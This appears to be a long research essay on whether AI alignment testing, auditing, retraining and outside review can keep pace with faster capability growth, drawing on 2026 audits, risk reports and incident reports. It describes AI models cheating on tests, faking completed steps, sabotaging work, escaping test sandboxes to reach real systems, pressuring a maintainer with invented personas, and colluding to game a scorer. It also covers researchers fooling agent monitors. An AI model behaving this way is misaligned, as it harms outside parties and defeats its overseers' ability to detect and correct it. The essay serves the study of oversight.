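A low success rate at real work is also less reassuring for safety than for forecasts of automated research. An agent that fails four times in five is too unreliable for a company to give it a project, but a model that succeeds in one of every five attempts to get around its restrictions would already be a serious problem for its developer. The 50% horizon, or one at a still lower success rate, is therefore a better guide to what safety testers should look for than the 80% horizon that Naam uses.

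## What re-testing, retraining and re-auditing involve, and how long each takes

If capabilities grow about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, a check that used to take half of the available time now takes all of it. How long a check takes depends on what the developer includes in it. Some steps finish within hours, but outside review of a written risk assessment can take more than two months. The clearest public dates come from Anthropic and METR, so other developers may be faster or slower.

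### Running the old tests again

Rerunning fixed tests is the simplest step. Anthropic, for example, gives new models coding problems that they can pass only by cheating, once without further instructions and once with an instruction not to cheat. It found that Mythos Preview cheated slightly less often than earlier models in both versions.

These problems don't depend on one another, so a company with enough computers can run them all at once and finish in about the time the slowest one takes. Developers don't usually say how long their full set takes, but the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview gives some idea. In that time, staff ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel, including a large automated audit and a replay of a week's real coding requests from employees, and compiled the findings into a recommendation for the company's research leadership.

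Tests of long tasks can't finish that quickly. If the hypothetical agent works for three days on each job, testers need three days to see one complete job, however many copies they run.

Tests that involve people are slow too. In two scientific exercises described in the Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help, and graders then assessed their reports. Those exercises measured capability, but alignment tests that rely on human judges are slow for the same reason.

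### Replacing the tests that have become too easy

In one of Anthropic's newer hacking tests, models try to turn real flaws in Firefox 147 into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had done this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did far better, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic had to run a second version without them to find out what else the model could do. The company doesn't report how long it took to build either version.

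AI can already do much of the work of building these tests. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an agent that designs, codes and runs a test for any behaviour a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with a deliberately planted behaviour from models without it.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, does something similar for conversations. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the user and simulates the tools, and another scores how the tested model behaved. Anthropic says a researcher can test each hypothesis with minutes of hands-on work, instead of building the simulated workplace and reading every transcript by hand.

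The test-building agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to have a test for already. A researcher still has to think of a behaviour before asking an agent to test for it.

### Searching for problems that no test covers

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be well behaved or the auditors may have searched badly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposes a way to tell which. One team trains a model to have a fault, and auditors who don't know what the fault is try to find it. In the paper's experiment, human research teams investigated a model trained to keep a goal secret.

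People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to produce reliable statistics. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an AI investigator, which could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, a single investigator found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing the investigator.

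Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

A later experiment shows how much that reading matters. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions and ran Petri on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

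On its own, the AI auditor clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but left this out of its overall reports on the other two models. Those models' average scores didn't help either, because even the harmless versions misbehaved in erratic ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

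Two hours is encouraging, but these saboteurs were fairly easy to catch. They had not been trained to hide their behaviour from auditors, and some stated their intentions outright. A model that concealed its aims, or behaved well because it recognised the audit, would have been much harder to identify.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator, allowed up to ten guesses about each model, identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation. It succeeded more than half the time with the best tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. AuditBench compares 13 sets of tools, with 16 attempts per model for each set, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

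Auditing more often adds less confidence than those success rates might suggest. If every audit had an independent 50% chance of finding a fault, five audits would find it 97% of the time. But the chances aren't independent, because copies of the same agent tend to miss the same things. In one group of models that quietly opposed AI regulation, the investigator never found the behaviour through conversation, so running a thousand copies of it would probably not have helped. It found the behaviour 88% of the time when given a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

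Even when the agents had a good tool, they often used it only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They also struggled to tell real signs of a hidden behaviour from false ones. So a developer can't assume a better tool will raise the success rate without first watching an agent use it.

The automated part of an audit is quick. Petri, an auditing tool, runs more than 170 scenarios by default, with up to 30 exchanges each. Meridian Labs' documentation for a current version, *Inspect Petri*, estimates that a full default run typically takes a few hours. Anthropic has used Petri as only one part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

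The full assessment of Mythos Preview took experts many hundreds of hours, and people read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Five hundred hours is more than twelve working weeks for one person, or a little over one week for ten people if they could divide the work perfectly.

Detecting rare behaviour takes far more transcripts. Anthropic saw early versions of Mythos Preview try to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of their responses in internal use. If a behaviour appears in exactly 0.01% of transcripts, an audit of 2,100 transcripts has only a 19% chance of seeing it once. For a 95% chance, testers need about 30,000. Clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, testers would need about three million transcripts for the same 95% chance. Auditors can improve these odds by creating situations that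 provoke the behaviour, but they have to know roughly which situations do so.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

After auditors find a failure, the developer needs to know what caused it to choose a repair. Anthropic describes several possible causes, including training that rewarded the bad behaviour directly and training that rewarded a milder fault, such as cheating on coding tests, which then led to worse behaviour. Both should leave traces in the training tasks or data.

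Other failures are harder to trace. A model can learn bad behavior in pretraining that later training doesn't fully suppress, which is how Anthropic explains the blackmail Claude models have attempted in tests. Bad behavior can also come from an unbalanced mixture of examples that all look harmless individually, so there is no single bad example to find and remove.

Anthropic screens training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. It found and fixed many problems this way before training Mythos Preview, but it hasn't measured how many it misses, and some got through. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got past network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut.

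The diagnosis with the best-documented dates began in July 2026, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes these and a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute partly to two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

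The full analysis was still under way on that date and came out by 10 September. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* that the company's search had by then found a fourth affected test. The diagnosis therefore took at least a month from the first public report, even though AI could do most of the searching.

Anthropic paused evaluations before it had a diagnosis and, by its own account, installed a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to break out of a test. Such measures can reduce the danger within weeks, but they don't change the model's alignment.

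Anthropic had already described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, so a developer can know about a fault, train several more models, and still find the fault in them. For these two problems, the time from discovery to complete repair is longer than any of the intervals above, and the repair may still be incomplete.

### Retraining and checking the result

Mythos Preview is a more successful case. Anthropic discovered the model's most severe misbehaviour after its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and had largely trained it out by the time the system card appeared on 7 April. Discovery, retraining and the new assessment therefore took at most six weeks. The card doesn't date each discovery and fix, so some fixes may have been much quicker.

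Six weeks is encouraging, but it isn't a good estimate for every failure. The repair was only partial, and Anthropic could search logs for evidence of the misbehaviour. A developer might need far longer to repair a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances, because it would be hard to confirm that the fault was gone.

The developer then has to test the repaired model for both the original fault and new ones, and the old tests may not be good enough. Anthropic's automated audit had not shown how severe the problem in Mythos Preview was, so the company had to improve the audit and add more specific tests before it could judge the repair.

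The developer can't just train the model on the scenarios it failed and run them again, because the model might learn to pass those scenarios without changing much elsewhere. For this reason, Anthropic generally keeps the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios in its alignment tests separate from those in training. If a repair fails, the developer may need more new scenarios for the next attempt.

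Revalidation time is hard to predict because a repair can fail or cause another serious problem. Suppose one round of retraining and checking takes two weeks, and half of all repairs go wrong in one of these ways. The developer will need two rounds on average, or four weeks, but one time in eight it will still have an unresolved problem after three rounds, or six weeks.

### Writing and reviewing the risk assessment

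The test results then go into a written assessment of the model's risk, which can be long. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to more than 60 pages and argues for eight main claims. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, so its newest evidence was about a month old when it was published.

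Outside review takes longer. Anthropic (2025) finished the main draft of its pilot report on sabotage and sent it to reviewers in August 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with an internal review and one by METR.

METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) later assessed part of the company's February risk report. Anthropic's August risk report went to Jurkovic and colleagues for review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

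| Document | Start of interval | End of interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Draft sent for review, 20 August 2025 | Report and reviews published, 28 October 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | First reviewed version, 11 February 2026 | METR's review published, 12 March 2026 | 4 weeks |
| February 2026 risk report, section on automated research | February 2026 | METR's review published, 8 May 2026 | About 10 weeks or more |
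| METR's report on four companies | End of period assessed, 16 March 2026 | Report announced, 19 May 2026 | 9 weeks |
| August 2026 risk report, section on misalignment | Report published, 14 August 2026 | METR's review published, 20 October 2026 | 9½ weeks |

These intervals measure calendar time, including waiting, revisions, and negotiations over what the public may see. For the August review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and remove text, though METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing. Even this lightweight review appeared more than nine weeks after the report. If most of that time went on waiting and negotiating, more reviewers might not have made it much faster.

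Whether revalidation time should include outside review depends on how confident the developer wants to be. If the company's own judgement is enough, revalidation ends when its staff finish their assessment. If an independent organisation has to agree, the time for its review counts too. The August report took about 14 weeks from the end of the period it covered, so the invented figure of three months in several examples above is quite realistic for a check that includes outside review.

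### Why more computers help only up to a point

A developer can shorten some of these steps by splitting the work among more computers. This is easy to do when running thousands of short conversations, searching training data or scanning old transcripts. Other steps have to happen in order. Retraining can't start until someone has a reasonable idea of the fault, and testing the repaired model has to wait until retraining has produced it.

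Suppose a complete check takes 12 weeks. Eight of those weeks consist of work that AI auditors and extra computers can do ten times faster, and four consist of work that has to run in sequence at its present speed. The eight weeks shrink to 0.8, so the check takes 4.8 weeks. If everything had become ten times faster, it would take 1.2. Even with unlimited computers the check can't take less than four weeks, a threefold improvement at best. In general, if T is the original time, S the sequential part, and k the speed-up of the rest,

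new time = S + (T − S)/k.

Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and it means that shortening the four weeks of sequential work helps most. After the tenfold speed-up, doubling the number of computers again saves less than three days, while cutting a week of sequential work saves the full week.

Sequential work can get shorter or longer. If the company makes its three-day agent run twice as fast, testers can watch a whole job in a day and a half. But developers also keep building models that can do longer jobs, which take longer to test. To see how Mythos 5.2 behaved near the end of its 30-hour Fermat proof, a tester would have needed more than a day for each attempt. If the testers changed the instructions after each attempt, five attempts would have taken over six days.

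Gathering experience from real use is also hard to speed up. Employees give a model tasks that testers wouldn't think of, in systems with unexpected faults and missing permissions. Early versions of Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when they lacked access they needed for a task or when something had broken.

The 24-hour review tried to reproduce this experience by replaying a week of real requests. Replay saves time, but once the new model does something different from the old one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Letting more employees use the model provides more varied experience in less time, but it also exposes more of the company's systems to an unchecked model. Anthropic noticed this conflict during the review, when it had limited access to a small group.

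Human judgement can be partly split up, because ten people can read ten transcripts at once, but there can still be too much to read. In the earlier example with one cover-up per million transcripts, testers needed three million transcripts to be reasonably sure of seeing one. If an AI monitor wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand, testers have to separate roughly three real cases from about 3,000 false alarms, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. Someone then has to weigh all the evidence together and decide whether the model is safe to use, and adding people to that decision may well slow it down.

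### Whether AI speeds up checking as much as research

Suppose AI doubles the rate of capability growth and also doubles the speed of the divisible work, which takes up eight weeks of the 12-week check. The check now takes eight weeks, a third less than before, but the available time has halved, so the ratio of revalidation time to available time rises by a third. To keep the ratio unchanged, AI would have to make the divisible work four times as fast.

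Capability research also has sequential steps, since researchers have to wait for training runs and experiments. METR's estimate that Anthropic improves its models about 1.9 times as fast as before already includes those delays. No comparable estimate exists for alignment checks, so the comparison depends on less direct evidence.

Some of that evidence is very favourable to checking. AI can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, build a test scenario in minutes and repeat an audit thousands of times, none of which people could do unaided. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports a result in a related area. In February 2026 the company set out to build a method that would find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its public bug bounties combined. It met this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three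 months early.

Finding ways past a filter is well suited to automation because each attempt either gets through or doesn't. Much coding and machine-learning research is too, because a program can score the result. Alignment audits are harder to automate because a strange transcript may show a hidden goal, a harmless mistake or a confusing test, and an AI auditor often can't tell which. Treutlein and colleagues needed a person to expose two of their three saboteurs, and AI models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

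Experiments with planted faults could narrow this difference. Researchers know which faults they planted, so they can measure which auditing methods work and improve them, much as they do with capabilities. I expect AI auditors to improve considerably this way. But they may become good at finding the kinds of fault that researchers know how to plant, and natural faults may look different.

The targets in AuditBench were also weaker than the models a developer most needs to check. The investigator, built with Anthropic's software for Claude agents, examined versions of an open model from 2024. The results may not apply when a company uses its existing models to audit a new one, because the new model is usually more capable. A company that waits until the new model can audit itself, or a copy of itself, has to rely on the judgement of a model it hasn't yet checked.

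So far AI has clearly increased how much a developer can check, but there is much less evidence that it has reduced how long a complete check takes. Anthropic calls the relevant science unsettled. A developer could find out whether checking is getting faster by planting new faults of similar difficulty in each generation of models and recording how long its auditors take to find nine out of ten of them. If that time halves while capabilities grow twice as fast, the auditing is keeping up. The developer would still have to time the repairs separately, because finding faults faster doesn't shorten the next round of training.

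## How much time checks have been given, from GPT-4 to late 2026

A developer can give a check far less or far more time than it needs. A company may need three months to find out whether a new model hides its mistakes, yet deploy it after a day because its staff want it or a competitor has just released something better. A finished model may also wait for months while the company builds a product around it, and much of that wait may add nothing to confidence in the model.

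A shorter testing window therefore doesn't prove that the testing got worse. A company that used to test for six months and now tests for six weeks may have automated the work or dropped part of it. A serious fault found soon after the window closes is better evidence that testing ended too early. Occasionally, testers also say that they needed more time. There is public evidence of both kinds, most of it about Anthropic.

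### Six months for GPT-4, days for later models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after roughly six months of testing and safety work. A person who had tested the model told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A two-week check would probably have missed them.

The comment appeared in an April 2025 article, which reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days. The newspaper's sources said some testers were getting less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

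The reply is plausible for fixed tests, which are easy to speed up. But automation only speeds up tests a company already has, and GPT-4's testers may have needed two months because they had no test for what they eventually found. The dispute was also largely about dangerous capabilities. A few days may be enough to measure whether a model can explain how to culture a virus, but far too short to find out whether it has a hidden goal.

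There is much less evidence for 2026 about how long OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models. METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give its duration. METR's spring report on agents inside four companies, including OpenAI and Google, studied agents already in use, so it can't show how long either company tests a model before its staff start relying on it. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether OpenAI's testing periods have become longer or shorter since the newspaper's report.

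### A day for Claude Mythos Preview

Until February 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new snapshot as soon as the tests it ran during training looked good enough. Staff could use these early snapshots in coding tools that let an agent take many actions without asking a person first. Mythos Preview showed unusually large gains during training, and Anthropic became concerned that a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its own systems. For the first time, it held a model back for a separate 24-hour alignment review.

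During that day only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of employees' usual agentic tools. Staff working on alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) took part. They ran the automated audit, replayed employees' coding requests, and ran a variant of the audit in which they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They also checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities and how good it was at evading safeguards.

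The team also measured how much the model could work out in a single pass through its network, without writing any reasoning down. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can't detect such thinking. Meanwhile, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. The team combined its findings into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they lifted the block.

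The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test, the model received malicious hidden instructions and told the user about them instead of acting on them.

The review also found warning signs. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor flagging it. It was better at reasoning without writing the steps down, which made hidden scheming more plausible. It sometimes made up inputs or steps that it claimed to have completed, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs on difficult mathematics. Its competence made this behavior harder, but not impossible, to spot in the transcripts. The review therefore produced useful information in a day, including about dishonesty.

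The exercise still missed the worst behaviours. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In a later retrospective, the company described the exercise as a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. It blamed the auditor's trouble with long sessions, the rarity of the worst behaviours, the small group of users, and the deadline, which encouraged staff to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

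More time would have helped with only some of these problems. A longer review would have produced more transcripts and let people look for less obvious problems, but it would not have made the auditor able to imitate a long session or made the group any larger. If Anthropic had given the same team a week with the same tools, the team might well have missed the same behaviour.

To make better use of the same 24 hours, the company proposes rehearsing the tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that staff can fix technical problems before that window begins. It is also investing in tests that run inside the tools its agents actually use, which addresses the weakness in the auditor more directly than a longer window would.

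Anthropic thinks the review was worth having and intends to repeat it. That seems right, because previously there had been no separate review. Testing windows have therefore not all shortened. OpenAI was reportedly giving testers less time before public release, but Anthropic later added a day of testing before internal use, where there had been none. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's system card another six weeks later, so testers had one day if the concern is Anthropic's own use of the model, or about six weeks if the concern is use by others.

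### Can monitored use replace a longer check?

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude from the 24-hour review that testing before deployment remains necessary but can't be the main way developers control their models. They want developers to deploy in stages, monitor models live, prepare to handle incidents, and keep reassessing whether each model may stay in use.

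Mythos Preview supports them to the extent that monitored use exposed behaviour the review had missed. Anthropic could then retrain the model before giving it to most of its partners or writing the system card. To find everything in advance, a developer would have had to anticipate situations that came up in its employees' ordinary use of the model.

But this works only for failures that a company can notice and survive. If an agent shuts down a colleague's evaluation jobs, someone can restart them, but nobody can take back a copy of the model's weights once it has left the company. A staged deployment also takes time, and if the developer needs the experience from each stage before it can be confident in the model, that time counts as revalidation time even though it comes after deployment begins.

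### The review before internal use by August

By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report had a section on its review before internal deployment. According to the commentator Mowshowitz's summary, this early review has a "much shorter duration" out of practical necessity and mostly involves discussions among key stakeholders. Its evidence comes mostly or entirely from older snapshots. For the unreleased Model 2, Anthropic began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls.

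Starting with a limited deployment is an improvement on February, when the block on agentic use was lifted after the review. The reliance on older snapshots is harder to judge. Testing an earlier snapshot gives testers more days before the deadline, but the model has been trained further since, so the results may not apply to the version that staff will use. In February, the team had the first deployable version of Mythos Preview to test.

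The trade was probably reasonable for Model 2. Anthropic reported that its gain over earlier models was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so older evidence should have carried over better. After another jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview, discussions about an older snapshot would be much weaker support for deploying a model inside the company.

Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that it may come too late. If internal deployment is the biggest danger, the main review should come before that deployment becomes widespread. He concedes that up-to-date evidence would take a lot of resources to gather at that stage, but expects that developers will increasingly have to gather it anyway. However, internal use of a strong model speeds up research and supplies some of the best evidence about the model, so a company that delays this use gives up both.

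Time was short for the written report as well. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web, Claude judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, letting some evaluations leak in. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and thought these two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway.

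A fixed schedule for risk reports keeps a developer from postponing bad news indefinitely, but here it left the company with criticisms it had accepted and not fully addressed.

### What outside testers could conclude

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, which gave Apollo at most twelve days. According to the model's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test, Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

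This is about as clear a case as the public record offers of a check that needed more time, because the testers themselves reached that conclusion. Apollo also deserves credit for not turning a brief look into a reassuring verdict. The system card makes clear that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. If the company had only listed Apollo among its testers, readers would have had the impression of an independent check.

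METR likewise had only a limited window for testing Mythos Preview. A short or limited test can still find something important if the testers already have the right experiment. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview more likely than its predecessors to continue sabotage already under way, and Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that in most of these cases it did so covertly. The institute could compare several generations of models on this behaviour, whereas Apollo would have had to develop new experiments first. Outside testers with a few days can run the tests they have already built, but they can't do much if a model makes those tests uninformative.

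The kind of access matters too. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. A tester who could only send prompts to a finished model could hardly have learned either of these things, even with much more time.

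Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*). It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and says it aims to close the gap between what the evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The access could save a good deal of time, since evaluators who are already inside can follow a model through training instead of waiting for the company to finish a report. That depends on their seeing each model early enough, and the access will protect people only if the company waits for their answer.

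### Release dates and review dates

The dates of Anthropic's recent models allow a rough comparison of the speed of progress with the speed of checking. Fable 5 appeared on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, after another 69 days.

METR's two reviews of the August risk report covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. The review of misalignment by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared on 20 October, 97 days later, and the review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. The table shows these lags divided by the gaps between releases. If every release needs its own check, a ratio above 1 again means the checks are falling behind.

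| METR's review | Clock starts | Days | Ratio with an 84-day gap | Ratio with a 69-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 15 July, end of period covered | 97 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Misalignment | 14 August, report published | 67 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Automated research | 15 July, end of period covered | 113 | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| Automated research | 14 August, report published | 83 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The answer depends on when you start counting. Counted from the publication of Anthropic's report, the misalignment review took slightly less time than either gap, which is respectable for an outside organisation. But the evidence dates from 15 July, and someone who wants an independent opinion about the models now in use also has to count the month Anthropic spent finishing its report. On that basis, both reviews took longer than either gap. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed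 fine a year earlier and now seems like quite a while.

Fable 5.1 had been available for 65 days when METR's November review came out, and Fable 5.2 followed four days after the review. METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold became public nearly four months after the date it referred to. Meanwhile, Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily internally, according to Axios.

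Over the same 113-day delay, Anthropic's models would gain about nine AECI points at METR's main estimate of the recent pace, compared with fewer than five at the earlier pace. With the invented six-point range of validity, a 113-day review would still have applied to the newest models at the earlier pace, but would be out of date at the recent one.

### The spring reviews and Mythos Preview

The mismatch was larger in the spring, although no Fable model existed yet. METR's review of the earlier risk report's section on automated research appeared on 8 May. Anthropic dates that report only "February 2026", so the lag was at least 69 days. If the report came out with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic dates to 24 February, the lag was 73 days.

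That was also the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, so METR's opinion of Opus 4.6 and weaker models appeared 73 days after the company began using a much stronger one. An earlier METR review, of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, was far quicker. METR published it on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the report it examined, but by then Mythos Preview had been in internal use for 16 days. Even a review that took half as long would have finished just after that use began.

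METR's May assessment also shows an awkward benefit of being late. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The conclusion relied on a small staff survey whose answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

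METR eventually agreed, partly because more evidence had accumulated since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The delay made the review better informed. But some of that evidence was simply that nothing had gone wrong while people used the model, which could not have protected them if the original conclusion had been wrong.

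### What the lags can't show

These lags include waiting and negotiation, so they don't measure how long a check itself takes. METR wrote the November review as part of its much larger study of acceleration at Anthropic, and a standalone review might have appeared much sooner. METR may also have told Anthropic about its concerns well before the public heard of them.

Anthropic carries out its own assessment before a release, so Fable 5.1 did not go unchecked even though METR hadn't finished reviewing its predecessors. METR's reviews were opinions on a published risk assessment, and the release schedule didn't depend on them. Of the two autumn reviews, the one on automated research was longer and better informed. The one on misalignment was lightweight, and the three reviewers started too early to use the new access for evaluators.

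Release dates also don't track capability very closely. The August report covered Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use, so a model released some weeks later may have been no more capable than one METR had already considered. In that case, the old conclusions would apply for longer than the release dates suggest. Mythos Preview shows the opposite error, since anyone counting from its public announcement would have started six weeks too late.

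A proper comparison would require knowing when a developer first had each model in usable form, when its staff began relying on the model, and when each part of the alignment check ended. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the date its staff began relying on the model and enough about the 24-hour review to estimate when the first check took place. If every large developer published all these dates for each major model, readers could see whether checks end before use begins. Publishing them would take almost no effort and wouldn't reveal how anyone trains a model.

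## Whether enough checking time makes a jump safe

A large jump in capability could still go badly even if every developer published those dates and they showed that each check had ended before anyone relied on the model. The claim that a jump is dangerous only if it outpaces revalidation depends on four premises: nothing irreversible happens during the check, a finished check is informative, a repair exists and the developer can find it in time, and the developer acts on the result. The events of 2026 count against all four, though not equally.

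### Harm during the check

Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against people or organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

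Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated environments) used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the hacking benchmark they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept the cheated answers. OpenAI did not know about the hacking at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

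Anthropic responded to AISI's report by saying that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with no specific restrictions on how they could use the internet (CNN, 2026). It added that there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, promised to work with the rest of the industry on safer practices for high-risk tests.

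These replies are accurate but limited. The public can't get the models in that configuration, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed for a legitimate solution. The replies also address the danger to ordinary users, whereas the premise is about the danger of testing, and AISI chose the permissive conditions to make the test informative.

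More time would have added to this danger, because a more thorough check would have meant more runs and more exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise ten times would have about a 90% chance of at least one such incident. That figure assumes independent runs, but the real runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

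It can also take a long time for anyone to notice that a model has acted outside its test. AISI's agents started acting outside the exercise on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring flagged them on 28 July, and staff then ended every run within an hour. Anthropic was much slower in one case. Models broke into real systems in four of its own tests, all of which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found the fourth only in August, though it had happened in January. If that model had done something irreversible, the company might not have known for seven months.

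Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. That should be fixable, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block this kind of behaviour. But another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst of the four incidents because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything around the model was simulated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

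A developer could cut a model off from the outside world completely while testing it. The premise would then be close to true, but the developer would learn less about how the model treats real systems, and the model would have more reason to suspect a test. AISI is trying to find a compromise by using finer controls on internet access that keep some of the realism. The safety of running a check depends mainly on how well the testers contain and watch the model, which a longer schedule doesn't improve.

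### What a finished check is worth

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The score is useful only if the model behaves in real use much as it does in the tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. OpenAI reports that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests, and AISI can't rule out that it affected some of its own results.

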